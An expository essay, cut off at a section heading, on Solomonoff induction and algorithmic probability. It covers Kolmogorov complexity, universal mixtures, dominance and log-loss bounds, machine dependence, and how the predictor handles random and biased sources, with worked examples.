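# Algorithmic probability, random inputs and Pascal's mugging in universal agents

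## Background on programs, probability and randomness

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. It treats every computer program that could have produced the observations so far as a possible explanation, gives shorter programs more weight, and combines the programs' predictions according to those weights. AIXI is an idealised agent that weights possible environments in the same way and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run either exactly, but theorists study them as ideals because any difficulty that remains with unlimited time and memory must come from the method of reasoning.

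We ask how an ideal predictor should handle noise, and how an ideal agent should respond to an unlikely claim of a vast payoff. Noise tests whether a method that searches for short programs will find patterns where there are none. The claim of a vast payoff tests whether complicated hypotheses get little enough weight to keep them from determining the agent's decisions.

Ray Solomonoff published the theory in 1964. Sterkenburg recounts in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that Solomonoff's presentation was not fully rigorous. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, supplied the precise framework in 1970 and 1971. Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin had meanwhile independently arrived at the measure of complexity that the theory needs. In 2000, Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory and called the result AIXI.

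### Strings, measures and Bayes' rule

Data in this theory are written in bits, which loses no generality because text, images and measurements all have binary codes. A binary string is a finite row of 0s and 1s, such as 0110, and there are 2^n strings of length n. An infinite sequence is a row that never ends. A string x is a prefix of y if y begins with x, so 01 is a prefix of 0110.

A probability measure μ on infinite sequences gives each string x a number μ(x), the probability that the sequence begins with x. The empty string gets probability 1, and every string divides its probability fully between its two continuations:

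μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x).

Fair coin flips correspond to the uniform measure, under which each string of length n has probability 2^−n. A coin that lands 1 with probability 3/4 gives the string 110 probability 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 9/64. A measure can also put all its probability on one sequence, so the definition also covers deterministic laws. Under a measure μ, the conditional probability that the next bit is b after the string x is μ(xb)/μ(x), and this is used for prediction.

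Usually the predictor does not know μ. Suppose it has a countable list of candidate measures μ₁, μ₂, … and gives each a positive prior weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. Its overall probability for x is then the mixture

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

and Bayes' rule turns the prior weight of hypothesis i into a posterior weight, wᵢμᵢ(x)/ξ(x). Hypotheses that gave the data a high probability gain weight at the expense of the others. The prediction for the next bit is ξ(xb)/ξ(x), which is the average of the candidates' own predictions under their current weights. Since no term of the sum is negative, ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x) for every hypothesis on the list, and a good deal of the later theory grows out of that plain inequality.

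Suppose a predictor gives weight 0.99 to a fair coin and 0.01 to a device that prints only 1s, and then receives ten 1s. The coin gave them probability 1/1,024 and the device gave them probability 1, so the device now has about 91 per cent of the weight, and the predictor gives another 1 a probability of about 0.956. If the next symbol is a 0, the device's weight falls permanently to zero and the predicted probability of a 1 becomes exactly one half. With more data the prior matters less. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, consider one hundred 1s, to which a fair coin gives probability 2^−100, or about 10^−30. After such data, the all-1s hypothesis would have nearly all the weight even if its prior weight were one in a billion.

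Bayes' rule does not specify the prior weights. Hypotheses in an infinite list cannot all have the same positive weight, because the sum would exceed 1. Sterkenburg describes the mainstream Bayesian position as holding that no prior is universal, and that each expresses assumptions that help in some circumstances and hurt in others. Solomonoff proposed using program length to set the weights, which requires an exact definition of a program.

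### Machines and self-delimiting programs

Alan Turing described the Turing machine in 1936. It has an unlimited tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to do next. The machine halts when no rule applies, which may never happen. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can compute whatever a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. A universal machine is a Turing machine that takes a description of any other Turing machine and an input, and imitates that machine on that input. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory would be a universal machine, and we call the description it receives a program.

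No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. Bédard (2025) gives the standard proof in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. If such an algorithm existed, one could build a program that applies it to the program's own description and then does the opposite of the answer, so the answer would be wrong. Running a program can confirm that it halts, but not that it runs forever. As a result, a computation can approach several central quantities in the theory, but we can't determine how close it has come.

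Solomonoff proposed feeding coin flips to a universal machine and asking how likely each output is. A given program of length ℓ turns up with probability 2^−ℓ. Adding up 2^−ℓ over all the programs for a given output seems natural, but with ordinary programs that sum can be infinite. There are 2^n strings of length n, each with weight 2^−n, so if the machine accepts them all, every length adds 1 to the total.

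The repair is to require self-delimiting programs. The machine reads its program bit by bit and must halt without reading past the last bit, so the program itself marks its own end. It follows that no valid program is a prefix of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set, and their weights are 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. In general the total never exceeds 1, a fact known as Kraft's inequality. To see why, assign to each program p the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with p. That interval has length 2^−ℓ, and two intervals overlap only if one program is a prefix of the other. The intervals of valid programs therefore fit side by side into a line of length 1. Program length can now supply probabilities. (Predicting an unending sequence calls for a slight variant, a machine that goes on reading and printing. Algorithmic probability, written M, is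 the probability that such a machine, fed with coin flips, prints output beginning with a given string.)

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x and halts:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x },

where U is a fixed universal machine. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a row of one thousand 9s with a patternless number of a thousand digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s. For the other number there is nothing better than to write the digits into the program. Any string has a program of roughly this second kind, which also has to state the string's length so that the machine knows where to stop. For a string of 1,000 bits the statement of length costs about 20 bits more, plus a constant for the printing instruction.

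The value of K depends on the choice of U, but only up to a constant, because a second universal machine can run the first one's programs after reading a fixed-length interpreter for them. The constant hardly matters for long data, but it can matter a great deal for a single string. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that, for any given string, one can contrive a machine on which it has complexity 1. They ask for a "natural" machine without such a built-in bias towards particular strings, and admit that nobody has rigorously defined one.

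K is also uncomputable. Suppose a program could compute it. Then a slightly longer program could search for the first string whose complexity exceeds a billion bits and print it. But this search program would contain only the number one billion and some fixed instructions, which take far fewer than a billion bits, so the string's complexity would be less than a billion bits, a contradiction. A computation can still approximate K(x) by running all programs side by side and recording the length of the shortest one found so far that prints x. This length falls towards K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has stopped falling.

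### Why most strings have no short program

Chaitin (1975), in *Randomness and Mathematical Proof*, begins with two strings of twenty bits:

01010101010101010101

01101100110111100010

One 20-bit string is 01 written ten times. Another came from coin flips and has no evident rule. A fair coin produces each with the same probability, 2^−20, so this probability doesn't distinguish them. Compressibility does distinguish such strings, at least when they are long enough that the additive constants in program length stop mattering.

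Strings like the second are the overwhelming majority, and simple counting is enough to prove it. Fix a length n and ask how many strings of that length have a program more than c bits shorter than the string. Such a program has at most n − c − 1 bits, and the number of binary strings that short is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 2^(n−c) of the 2^n strings of length n can have a program shorter than n − c bits. This is a fraction below 2^−c. For c = 10, it is less than 1 in 1,024, whatever the value of n. Requiring programs to be self-delimiting reduces the number of short programs, so the bound still holds. A file compressor, however well designed, therefore cannot shorten most strings by much.

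However, one cannot prove that a particular long string belongs to this majority. Chaitin showed that no consistent system of axioms can prove that a particular string's complexity exceeds a certain bound, which is roughly the complexity of the axioms themselves.

K is also defined for measures, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. The uniform measure has a very short program, but almost none of the strings sampled from it do. A predictor can therefore have a simple, correct theory of coin flips without having a short description of the outcomes.

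### Four things people call random

*A random source* is a process whose outcomes follow a probability measure. In *Probability and Randomness*, Eagle insists on distinguishing the process from its product, and gives an example of a random process whose product is not random. Someone rolls two fair dice repeatedly, writing 1 for a double six and 0 for anything else. The process is pure chance, but the record is almost all 0s, with a 1 about once in 36 rolls, so a good code can store a long record in under a fifth of its length. When the source is known, its probabilities set the standard for a predictor, which in this example should assign a probability of 1/36 to a 1 on the next roll.

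*An incompressible string* is one with no program appreciably shorter than itself, regardless of how the string was produced. With probability above 99.9 per cent, a record of a million fair coin flips has no program more than 10 bits shorter than itself. An incompressible string can also be defined without any reference to chance, for example as the first million-bit string in numerical order whose complexity is at least a million bits. The counting argument guarantees that this string exists, though no practicable search would find it. For infinite sequences, the corresponding notion is Martin-Löf randomness, which requires a sequence to pass every computably specified statistical test for a given measure.

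*An arbitrary sequence* comes with no assumption about its source. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, discuss sequences such as 00 11 00 00 11 00 …, in which every second bit repeats the one before. The first bit of each pair may come from a coin, a novel or an opponent who wants the predictor to fail. Those bits have no true probability to match, so the predictor can fairly be expected to learn only the copied ones. Their more practical example is a classifier that separates black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is fairly simple, but any realistic probability measure over films might be very complex, and they think it is unclear what "realistic" would even mean.

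A *pseudorandom sequence* is produced by a short program from a short seed, and no fast computation can distinguish it from coin flips. For example, a stream cipher is meant to stretch a secret 128-bit key into a million such bits. Their Kolmogorov complexity is perhaps a few thousand bits, enough for the key and the cipher's instructions, so they are highly compressible. Someone with limited computing time and no key should still do no better than guess the bits. Solomonoff's predictor has no limit on computing time, so it can do better.

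An observer who receives a million bits with no apparent pattern may be unable to tell which of these descriptions applies. The theorems still differ, because what counts as a good prediction depends on the description.

### Expected utility

A predictor needs only accurate probabilities, but an agent also needs to know how much each outcome is worth, expressed as a number called its utility. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility. The standard rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of choosing between a certain $10 and a 50 per cent chance of $100. If utility equals money, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 = 50, compared with 10 for the certain payment, so the rule selects the gamble.

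The rule often favours acting on something that will probably not happen. A cheap treatment can be worthwhile for patients with a 10 per cent chance of a serious illness, even though nine in ten of them do not need it. The rule also sets no lower limit on the probabilities it takes into account. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion units of utility contributes 1,000 to the sum, twenty times the value of the $100 gamble. In Pascal's mugging, an improbable claim of a vast payoff dominates the calculation in this way. A claim can become less believable without losing influence on the decision if its payoff grows faster than its probability shrinks.

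## How algorithmic probability is assigned to a sequence

An expected-utility calculation requires a probability for every outcome, and a forecast requires one for every possible next bit. Solomonoff's theory derives all of these from M(x), the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when a fair coin flip determines each bit of its program.

### Coin flips on the input tape

The experiment uses a monotone machine, which can go on reading and printing indefinitely. It reads an input tape once from left to right, writes an output tape once from left to right, and keeps intermediate results on a work tape. It can never retract a printed bit, so further input can only lengthen the output. A universal monotone machine U can imitate every other monotone machine. Its input starts with a self-delimiting codeword for the machine to imitate, and U treats all the later bits as that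 machine's input.

If U prints x after reading the program p, it also prints x on every longer input that begins with p. Counting all these inputs separately would count the same coin flips many times over, so the definition uses only minimal programs. A program p is minimal for x if U's output begins with x once U has read p, and no shorter beginning of p is enough. No minimal program for x is a prefix of another. They are therefore mutually exclusive results of the coin flips, and their probabilities add up:

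M(x) = sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, reaches the same number by counting. Take all the inputs of some large length L and find the fraction that make the machine print x, with or without something after it. A minimal program p is the beginning of a fraction 2^−ℓ(p) of these inputs. As L grows, the total fraction rises to M(x). A short program gets more weight because more of the long inputs begin with it.

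A universal machine is too rich for calculation by hand, but a toy machine with four instructions shows the procedure.

| Input begins with | Probability | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | prints 0s forever |
| 10 | 1/4 | prints 010101… forever |
| 110 | 1/8 | copies the rest of the input to the output |
| 111 | 1/8 | prints 00 and then nothing more |

Let T(x) be the probability that the toy machine's output begins with x, and suppose the first two bits are 00. Three minimal programs print these bits: 0, 111 and 11000, which is the copying instruction followed by the two bits to copy. So T(00) = 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 = 21/32. Program 111 stops printing after 00, and the copying program needs one more bit to print 000, so T(000) = 1/2 + 1/64 = 33/64. Only the copying instruction can produce 001, so T(001) = 1/64. Dividing by T(00) gives a probability of 33/42, or about 0.79, that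 the next bit is 0, and 1/42, or about 0.02, that it is 1. The remaining 8/42 is the probability that the machine is running 111 and prints no next bit.

This is Bayes' rule in another form. The four instructions have prior weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and they give the data 00 the probabilities 1, 0, 1/4 and 1. Their posterior weights are therefore 16/21, 0, 1/21 and 4/21. If the data had been 01, the alternating program would have had most of the weight, and the probability that the next bit is 0 would have been 17/18.

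### How definite programs represent chance

M includes hypotheses that involve chance, such as a biased coin, even though a complete input fixes every bit of the output. It does this through programs that use part of the input as a source of randomness. Troiani and Murfet (2026) call these programs samplers in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*. A sampler reads its code and then goes on reading coin flips, which determine what it prints. The copying instruction above is a very simple sampler.

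A sampler that reads two bits at a time and prints 0 if both are 0, and 1 otherwise, behaves like a coin that lands 1 with probability 3/4. If its code is c bits long, 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 minimal programs begin with this code and print 110, each with c + 6 bits. Together they contribute 9 × 2^−(c+6) = 2^−c × 9/64, where 9/64 is the probability of 110 under the biased coin. Each program is a deterministic explanation of the data, and their sum represents the probabilistic hypothesis with a prior weight of 2^−c. In Hutter's more general formulation, every probabilistic hypothesis in the theory is a weighted average of deterministic ones, so a sum over deterministic programs already includes it.

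Samplers can also represent whole families of hypotheses. Statisticians often use a model with continuous parameters and average over them with a prior. Troiani and Murfet constructed one fixed sampler for each such model that meets certain smoothness and computability conditions. The sampler first draws the parameters, to an ever finer resolution, and then draws the data. The probability it assigns to any data string is within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's averaged probability.

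### A weighted mixture of semimeasures

Levin's construction starts from hypotheses instead of programs, and these hypotheses are semimeasures. Unlike a measure, a semimeasure ν can have ν(x0) + ν(x1) less than ν(x), and it can give the empty string a probability below 1. A semimeasure is lower semicomputable if some computation produces rising estimates of ν(x) that converge to the true value, even if it never shows how close the estimates are.

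Any monotone machine that reads coin flips defines a lower semicomputable semimeasure, namely the probability that its output begins with x. Conversely, every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some monotone machine, apart from its value on the empty string. Since a computation can list all the monotone machines, it can list all these semimeasures too, as ν₁, ν₂, and so on. A universal mixture gives each a positive weight:

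ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

The weights must be lower semicomputable and add up to at most 1. The usual choice is 2^−K(ν), which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs.

Ordinary measures look like more natural hypotheses than semimeasures, and Hutter explains that Solomonoff did consider a mixture over all computable measures. However, no computation can list them, because it would have to determine which machines go on printing forever, which runs into the halting problem. Levin's larger class, which includes semimeasures, avoids this difficulty by admitting the machines that stop.

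Researchers had long known that M and ξ agree up to constant factors. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the two constructions yield exactly the same class of functions, again setting aside the empty string. In one direction the proof is a regrouping. Collect the minimal programs in M(x) according to their codewords, and let cᵢ be the length of the codeword for the machine that gives νᵢ. Then

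M(x) = 2^−c₁ ν₁(x) + 2^−c₂ ν₂(x) + …

which is a universal mixture. In the other direction, one starts with the weights and builds a universal machine to match. A hypothesis of weight 3/8, for example, gets one codeword of two bits and another of three, because 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. If the weight is known only through rising estimates, the construction hands out a further codeword whenever the estimate rises. The weights add up to at most 1, so the codewords never run out.

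*A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) extends the result by replacing the fair coin with any computable measure that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. With suitable universal machines, the resulting class is still the same.

### Dominance and the bound on log loss

Let ν be any lower semicomputable semimeasure, say the one at place j in the list. Like any mixture, M is at least as large as each of its terms, so

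M(x) ≥ 2^−cⱼ ν(x) for every string x.

This property is dominance. The constant 2^−cⱼ may be small, but it does not depend on x or on the length of x.

Dominance limits how much worse M can predict than any rival on the list. The logarithmic loss, or log loss, of a forecast is −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the forecast gave to the bit that then occurred. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs one bit and 1/1,024 costs ten. The successive forecasts for a string multiply to give the probability of the whole string, so M's total loss is −log₂ M(x). Taking logarithms in the inequality gives

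−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + cⱼ.

A rival with a 100-bit codeword therefore does better than M by at most 100 bits in total, whether the data run to a thousand symbols or a billion. The bound assumes nothing about where the data come from. If they follow a deterministic rule with a 100-bit codeword, then ν(x) = 1 and M's entire loss is at most 100 bits. Each time M gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most 100 times. (When the data come from a random source, the same inequality makes M's predictions converge to the true probabilities.)

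Giving every string some positive probability would not be enough. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, compares a machine that copies its input with a machine that prints only 0s. The copier gives a string of n zeros probability 2^−n, while the other machine gives it probability 1. As n grows, the copier's probability falls below any fixed positive fraction of the other machine's, and its excess loss grows by one bit with each symbol.

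### Missing probability and Solomonoff's normalisation

M is a semimeasure rather than a measure because some programs, as in the toy machine, print x and then keep running without printing anything more. Wood and colleagues showed that M loses probability in this way after every string. For any program whose output begins with x, there is a longer program that starts with an instruction to imitate the original but stop after printing n bits, where n is the length of x. This longer program prints only x. The instruction adds K(n) bits plus a constant, so the fraction of M(x) lost is at least a constant times 2^−K(n).

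Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets out why a Bayesian should object. People whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept some set of bets on which they are certain to lose. Solomonoff's remedy is to rescale the predictions at each step so that they add up to 1. Normalised M gives the empty string probability 1 and continues by the rule

M_norm(xb) = M_norm(x) × M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)),

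where b is the next bit. In the toy example, the predictions after 00 rise from 33/42 and 1/42 to 33/34 and 1/34, and the ratio between them stays the same. As Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, point out, M_norm(x) is never below M(x), so dominance survives, and so does the log-loss bound. The alternative is to leave M as it is and read the missing part as the probability that the sequence ends.

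### A row of zeros

Suppose the data so far are n zeros. A short program prints zeros forever, so the probability M assigns to n zeros stays above a fixed positive constant however large n is. The forecast for the next bit therefore depends mainly on the probability M assigns to n zeros followed by a 1.

A program can produce n zeros followed by a 1 by containing the shortest description of n, printing n zeros and then printing a 1. This program has K(n) bits plus a constant, so the string's probability is at least a constant times 2^−K(n). There is also an upper bound. A sequence can have its first 1 in only one place, so the probabilities of these strings for different values of n add up to at most 1. They are also lower semicomputable, and any lower semicomputable set of probabilities over the whole numbers with a total of at most 1 is bounded by a constant times 2^−K(n). The string's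 probability is therefore 2^−K(n) up to a constant factor, as Hutter and Muchnik (2007) state in *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences*. Dividing it by the probability of n zeros gives the probability that a 1 comes next, which is also about 2^−K(n).

This probability does not fall smoothly as n grows. The number 2^20, which is 1,048,576, has a short description because specifying the exponent 20 is enough, and that takes 9 bits in a standard self-delimiting code for whole numbers. A typical number between 2^20 and 2^21 takes 29 bits in a similar code, 9 for the number of digits and 20 for the digits after the leading 1. Even if the instruction to raise 2 to a power takes another ten bits, a break after 2^20 zeros is about a thousand times as probable as a break after a typical number of zeros in that range. Using a different machine changes these probabilities by constant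 factors, but for large enough numbers, a break after a simple number of zeros is still much more probable than a break after a typical number of similar size.

Hutter discusses the effect with sunrises in place of zeros, and concedes that it looks odd to fear doom more on day 2^20 than on a comparable day. He replies that special dates do sometimes matter, as the software problems that people anticipated for 1 January 2000 show, and that some natural processes follow simple sequences, such as the doubling of cells in an early embryo. He adds that we seldom know exactly where a sequence began, and that averaging over the possible starting points smooths out the peaks. Above all, the peaks are limited in total, since the sum of 2^−K(n) over all n is at most 1. This last point seems to me more persuasive than the examples, because it holds whatever the data are about.

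The classical alternative is Laplace's rule, which gives a break after n zeros the probability 1/(n + 2). Laplace counted 1,826,213 sunrises, so he put the chance of no sunrise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. His rule has no irregular peaks, but its probabilities of a break add up to infinity, so it gives probability zero to the hypothesis that the zeros continue forever, however many have appeared. M gives that hypothesis a positive probability, which approaches 1 as more zeros appear.

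### Dependence on the machine

Like K, M depends on the choice of universal machine, and for short data the differences can be arbitrarily large. Neth gives the example of a sequence that begins with ten zeros. On a natural machine, the program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by endless ones, so the next digit is more likely to be a zero. On what he calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter, so a one is more likely.

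Such a machine is easy to build. If the input to U′ starts with ten 1s, U′ runs the rest as a program for U. Otherwise, it prints ten zeros and then ones forever. U′ is universal because it can run every program for U with ten extra bits of input. But after ten zeros, it assigns a probability of at least 1,023/1,024 to the next bit being 1.

The same example supports the defenders' main reply. If the eleventh bit is 0, the odd hypothesis is ruled out, and U′ makes the same predictions as U from then on. Its total log loss never exceeds U's by more than ten bits. More generally, any two versions of M dominate each other, and with probability 1 their predictions converge as data accumulate. Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter adds two qualifications. Every pair of versions has exceptional sequences on which their predictions never converge. And if one fixes the data before choosing the machines, the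 ratio between their probabilities for those data can take any value. Neth also objects that convergence holds for the ideal predictors, but not always for the computable approximations people could use instead.

Hutter grants that predictions from short sequences can be arbitrary. He proposes putting everything we already know into a long string y, then predicting how y followed by the new data x will continue. This makes the choice among "reasonable" machines matter less. The restriction to reasonable machines is necessary because one can build a machine like U′ for any finite y.

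### Whether simplicity does any work

Making a program one bit shorter doubles its weight, and advocates of the theory present M as a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. Sterkenburg used his 2015 theorem to question this reading. If a coin lands 1 three times in four, the five-bit input 11111 has a probability of about 0.24 and the two-bit input 00 about 0.06, so shorter inputs are no longer always more probable. But this coin yields the same class of functions as a fair one. The preference for short programs might therefore come from one way of writing M down rather than from M itself.

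He raised a similar objection to Hutter's argument that weights of 2^−K(ν) are the best choice because no other lower semicomputable weights exceed them by more than a constant factor. The list of semimeasures includes the mixture with exactly those weights, at some place k. In any universal mixture, this entry has some weight wₖ and can be replaced by the semimeasures it combines. The replacement adds wₖ × 2^−K(νᵢ) to the weight of each hypothesis νᵢ but leaves the probability of every string unchanged. Every universal mixture can therefore be written with weights that have the property Hutter cited, so the property gives no reason to prefer one mixture over another.

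In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg argues that the distinctive merit of these predictors is that they are reliable on data from any computable source, and that the proof of this uses only dominance. He finds it unclear what Occam's razor adds. Wood and colleagues, including Hutter, had earlier constructed a semimeasure that dominates all the others but is not a universal mixture, because it gives the two values of the first bit probabilities of exactly one half, which sum to one. It has the same kind of predictive guarantee. They left open whether the further properties of M bring any benefit.

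Defenders can answer that dominance requires only some positive constant, and that the size of the constant matters. With weights of 2^−K(ν), the bound on total error is proportional to the complexity of the true source. Hutter shows that another weighting with a short program can improve this bound by at most a constant, and that for most sources errors on this scale are unavoidable. He also claims that these weights give exact hypotheses, such as "this coin is fair", a positive probability, and that they change by only a constant factor when one redescribes the hypotheses in a simple way. He further claims that they penalise a theory built to fit known evidence, because the theory's program has to contain the information in that evidence.

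Both sides can accept that, as Hutter and Muchnik point out, every version of M dominates each ν with a constant of the order of 2^−K(ν). All versions therefore share a guarantee that weakens as hypotheses become more complex, and to that extent the simplicity bias is real. But this bias follows from dominance, and the unspecified constants allow machines like U′, so Sterkenburg seems right that the theorems give no separate reason to expect simple hypotheses to do well on short data.

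### How computable the probabilities are

A computation can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−ℓ(p) whenever it finds a new minimal program p that prints x. The total rises towards M(x), so M is lower semicomputable. M is not computable, because a computable M would let someone compute a sequence that it always predicts badly.

Prediction needs the ratio M(xb)/M(x), which is harder to approximate. The estimates of M(xb) and M(x) both rise, but at different and unknown rates, so their ratio may move up or down. The ratio is limit computable, meaning that a computation can produce estimates that converge to it, but these estimates never provide a reliable upper or lower bound. Leike and Hutter proved that one can't do better in general, since the conditional probabilities of M are not lower semicomputable. Normalised M is also only limit computable. If it had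 rising estimates, one could subtract those for all the other strings of the same length from 1 to get falling estimates too, which would make it computable.

Removing the programs that stop printing would also repair the missing probability, but Leike and Hutter showed that for some universal machines the result is not even limit computable. Sterkenburg asks why anyone who has already given up computability should not use the mixture over all computable measures, which can serve as a genuine measure and covers every computable source. However, Hutter and Muchnik note that no computation can approximate this mixture, even in the limit.

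## Predicting data that come from a random source

Every program in the sum for M prints specific bits, so the shortest program that fits a record of coin flips is almost certainly about as long as the record, and it keeps growing as the flips go on. In *Solomonoff induction on a random string*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant objected that the predictor therefore cannot recognise noise, since a terabyte of it would leave the predictor with a program of about a terabyte, when an instruction of under ten bytes to pick bits at random would do.

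The programs do grow in this way, but the forecast depends only on how their total weight divides between those that print a 0 next and those that print a 1. Most of the weight belongs to programs that copy their input to the output. Their next input bit is still a coin flip, so half of that weight goes to each continuation. Some other programs copy the n bits seen so far and then print zeros forever, but they have to specify n, so they shift the forecast by only about 2^−K(n). For a typical n a little above a million, this shift is about two parts in a billion.

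The short instruction that the objector wanted is therefore already there, in the form of the copying program.

### A die that shows On or Off

A biased source makes a better test because a predictor can learn the bias. In the same discussion, someone rolls a die and writes Off for a 1 and On for any other number, so On has probability 5/6. An ideal code uses log₂(6/5), or about 0.263 bits, for each On and log₂ 6, or about 2.585 bits, for each Off. The average is 5/6 × 0.263 + 1/6 × 2.585, or about 0.65 bits per roll.

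Arithmetic coding gets arbitrarily close to this average as the record gets longer. The decoder treats its input as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 in the ratio 5 to 1 and prints On if the number lies in the larger, lower part and Off if it lies in the upper part. It then divides the part that contains the number in the same ratio and repeats the process. The record On, On, Off corresponds to the numbers from 125/216 to 150/216, or about 0.579 to 0.694. An input that begins 1010 represents a number between 0.625 and 0.6875, so it produces this record whatever bits follow.

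The fraction of inputs that produce a record equals the length of the record's interval. Here that is 25/216, which is also the record's probability, 5/6 × 5/6 × 1/6. Of the inputs that produce any given record, exactly 5/6 print On next. Each of these inputs is a program made up of a decoder followed by compressed data. Each program makes a definite prediction, but together they give the right odds.

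Decoders with the wrong ratio lose weight as the record grows. A decoder set for a probability of 4/5 needs about 0.0052 more bits per roll than the correct one. After 10,000 typical rolls, that adds up to about 52 bits, and its weight relative to the correct decoder has fallen by a factor of about 2^52. A program that copies the record without compression needs 0.35 more bits per roll than the correct decoder, so its weight becomes negligible much sooner. M's forecast approaches 5/6 but never equals it exactly, because the other programs keep some weight.

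### Program encodings that break the prediction

One participant tried to design encodings that would defeat this argument. Each program prints a finite record, with 1 for On and 0 for Off, and then halts. The first encoding writes every ordinary program bit as a pair that begins with 0. Any pair that begins with 1 adds a 0 to the output just before the program halts. After 100 rolls, the compressed data fill about 65 places. An ordinary pair that extends the record correctly can go in only one place, while a pair that adds a 0 can go in about 65. The participant calculated that the probability of On would drop from 5/6 to about 1/78.

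This predictor counts programs that have halted, whereas M counts inputs on which a monotone machine has printed the record so far, whether or not the machine ever stops. As a reply in the discussion pointed out, an arithmetic decoder keeps reading forever, so it never reaches the point where the extra zeros would appear. Log loss also shows that the encoding violates the theory's conditions. An On adds 6.3 bits of loss if its forecast was 1/78, against 0.26 bits under the true probability. Dominance limits the total excess loss to a fixed amount, so a predictor with this property cannot keep making such forecasts.

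The other encoding lets a program copy its data directly if its first bit is 1. If the first bit is 0, the machine runs an ordinary program but reads only every tenth bit. This makes compressed programs ten times as long but doesn't change their total weight. The nine ignored bits in every ten can take any values, so the number of versions of each program grows exactly as fast as the weight of each version shrinks.

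The participant then required the nine bits to be zeros, with any other value causing a syntax error and no output. This does break the prediction. A compressed record now takes about 6.5 bits per roll and a direct copy takes 1, so the forecast stays near one half. A universal monotone machine must be able to imitate any other machine after a codeword of fixed length. On this machine, the number of extra bits needed for imitation grows with the data. The machine therefore lacks dominance, because the probability it gives to a typical record falls below every fixed fraction of the die's own probability.

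### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this success is general. Let μ be any computable measure, and write M(b | x) for M(xb)/M(x), the predicted probability that b follows x. If μ generates the data, then with μ-probability 1

M(b | x) − μ(b | x) → 0

for each bit b as the record x grows. The theorem covers coins and dice, but also sources in which each symbol depends on the whole past in some complicated computable way.

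The proof, which Milovanov (2020) outlines in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, needs nothing about M except dominance. Let w be the positive constant for which M(x) ≥ w μ(x) on every string. Then

ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ ln(1/w).

Averaging the left side over records of length n drawn from μ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected extra log loss from predicting with M instead of μ. In natural logarithms, which change only the unit, this divergence is at most ln(1/w) for every n.

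Log loss adds up from symbol to symbol, so this divergence is the sum of the expected divergences of the separate forecasts. If the true probability of a bit is p and the forecast is q, Pinsker's inequality says that the divergence of that forecast is at least 2(p − q)². Adding these up over all steps gives

total expected squared error ≤ ½ ln(1/w).

Because M's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1, the proof of the bound for the bit b assigns the missing probability in each forecast to the other bit. This leaves the forecast for b unchanged and lowers no probability, so dominance still holds. The bound gives the sum of squares a finite expected value, so the sum is finite with probability 1. Its terms must therefore shrink to zero, which proves the theorem.

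Since w is about 2^−K(μ), the bound is about 0.35 × K(μ). If the die has a 50-bit program and we ignore the constant factor in w, the expected squared errors add up to at most 17.3 over an unlimited number of rolls. Each forecast that is wrong by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most 1,733. For errors of 0.01 or more, the limit is about 173,000.

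Even if the average error is small, there could be a small chance of a very long run of errors. Hutter and Muchnik limited this chance with a sharper bound on a related distance, which is always at least as large as the squared error. Their bound implies that the total squared error exceeds ln(1/w) + c with probability at most e^(−c/2). For the die, the chance of a total above 55 is less than 1 in 20,000.

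The theorem limits the differences between probabilities but not their ratios, and it does not determine when the errors occur. Hutter and Muchnik give an example in which the ratio grows without limit. A source prints a 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n³), so with probability of about 0.45 it never prints a 1. After a row of zeros, M assigns a 1 a probability of about 2^−K(n), which is at least a constant times 1/n². M therefore overestimates the chance of a 1 by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n, even though the difference between the two probabilities goes to zero. A forecaster who cares about squared error can ignore this overestimate, but it would matter to an agent for whom that 1 carried an enormous payoff.

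### Whether a coin can exploit the predictor

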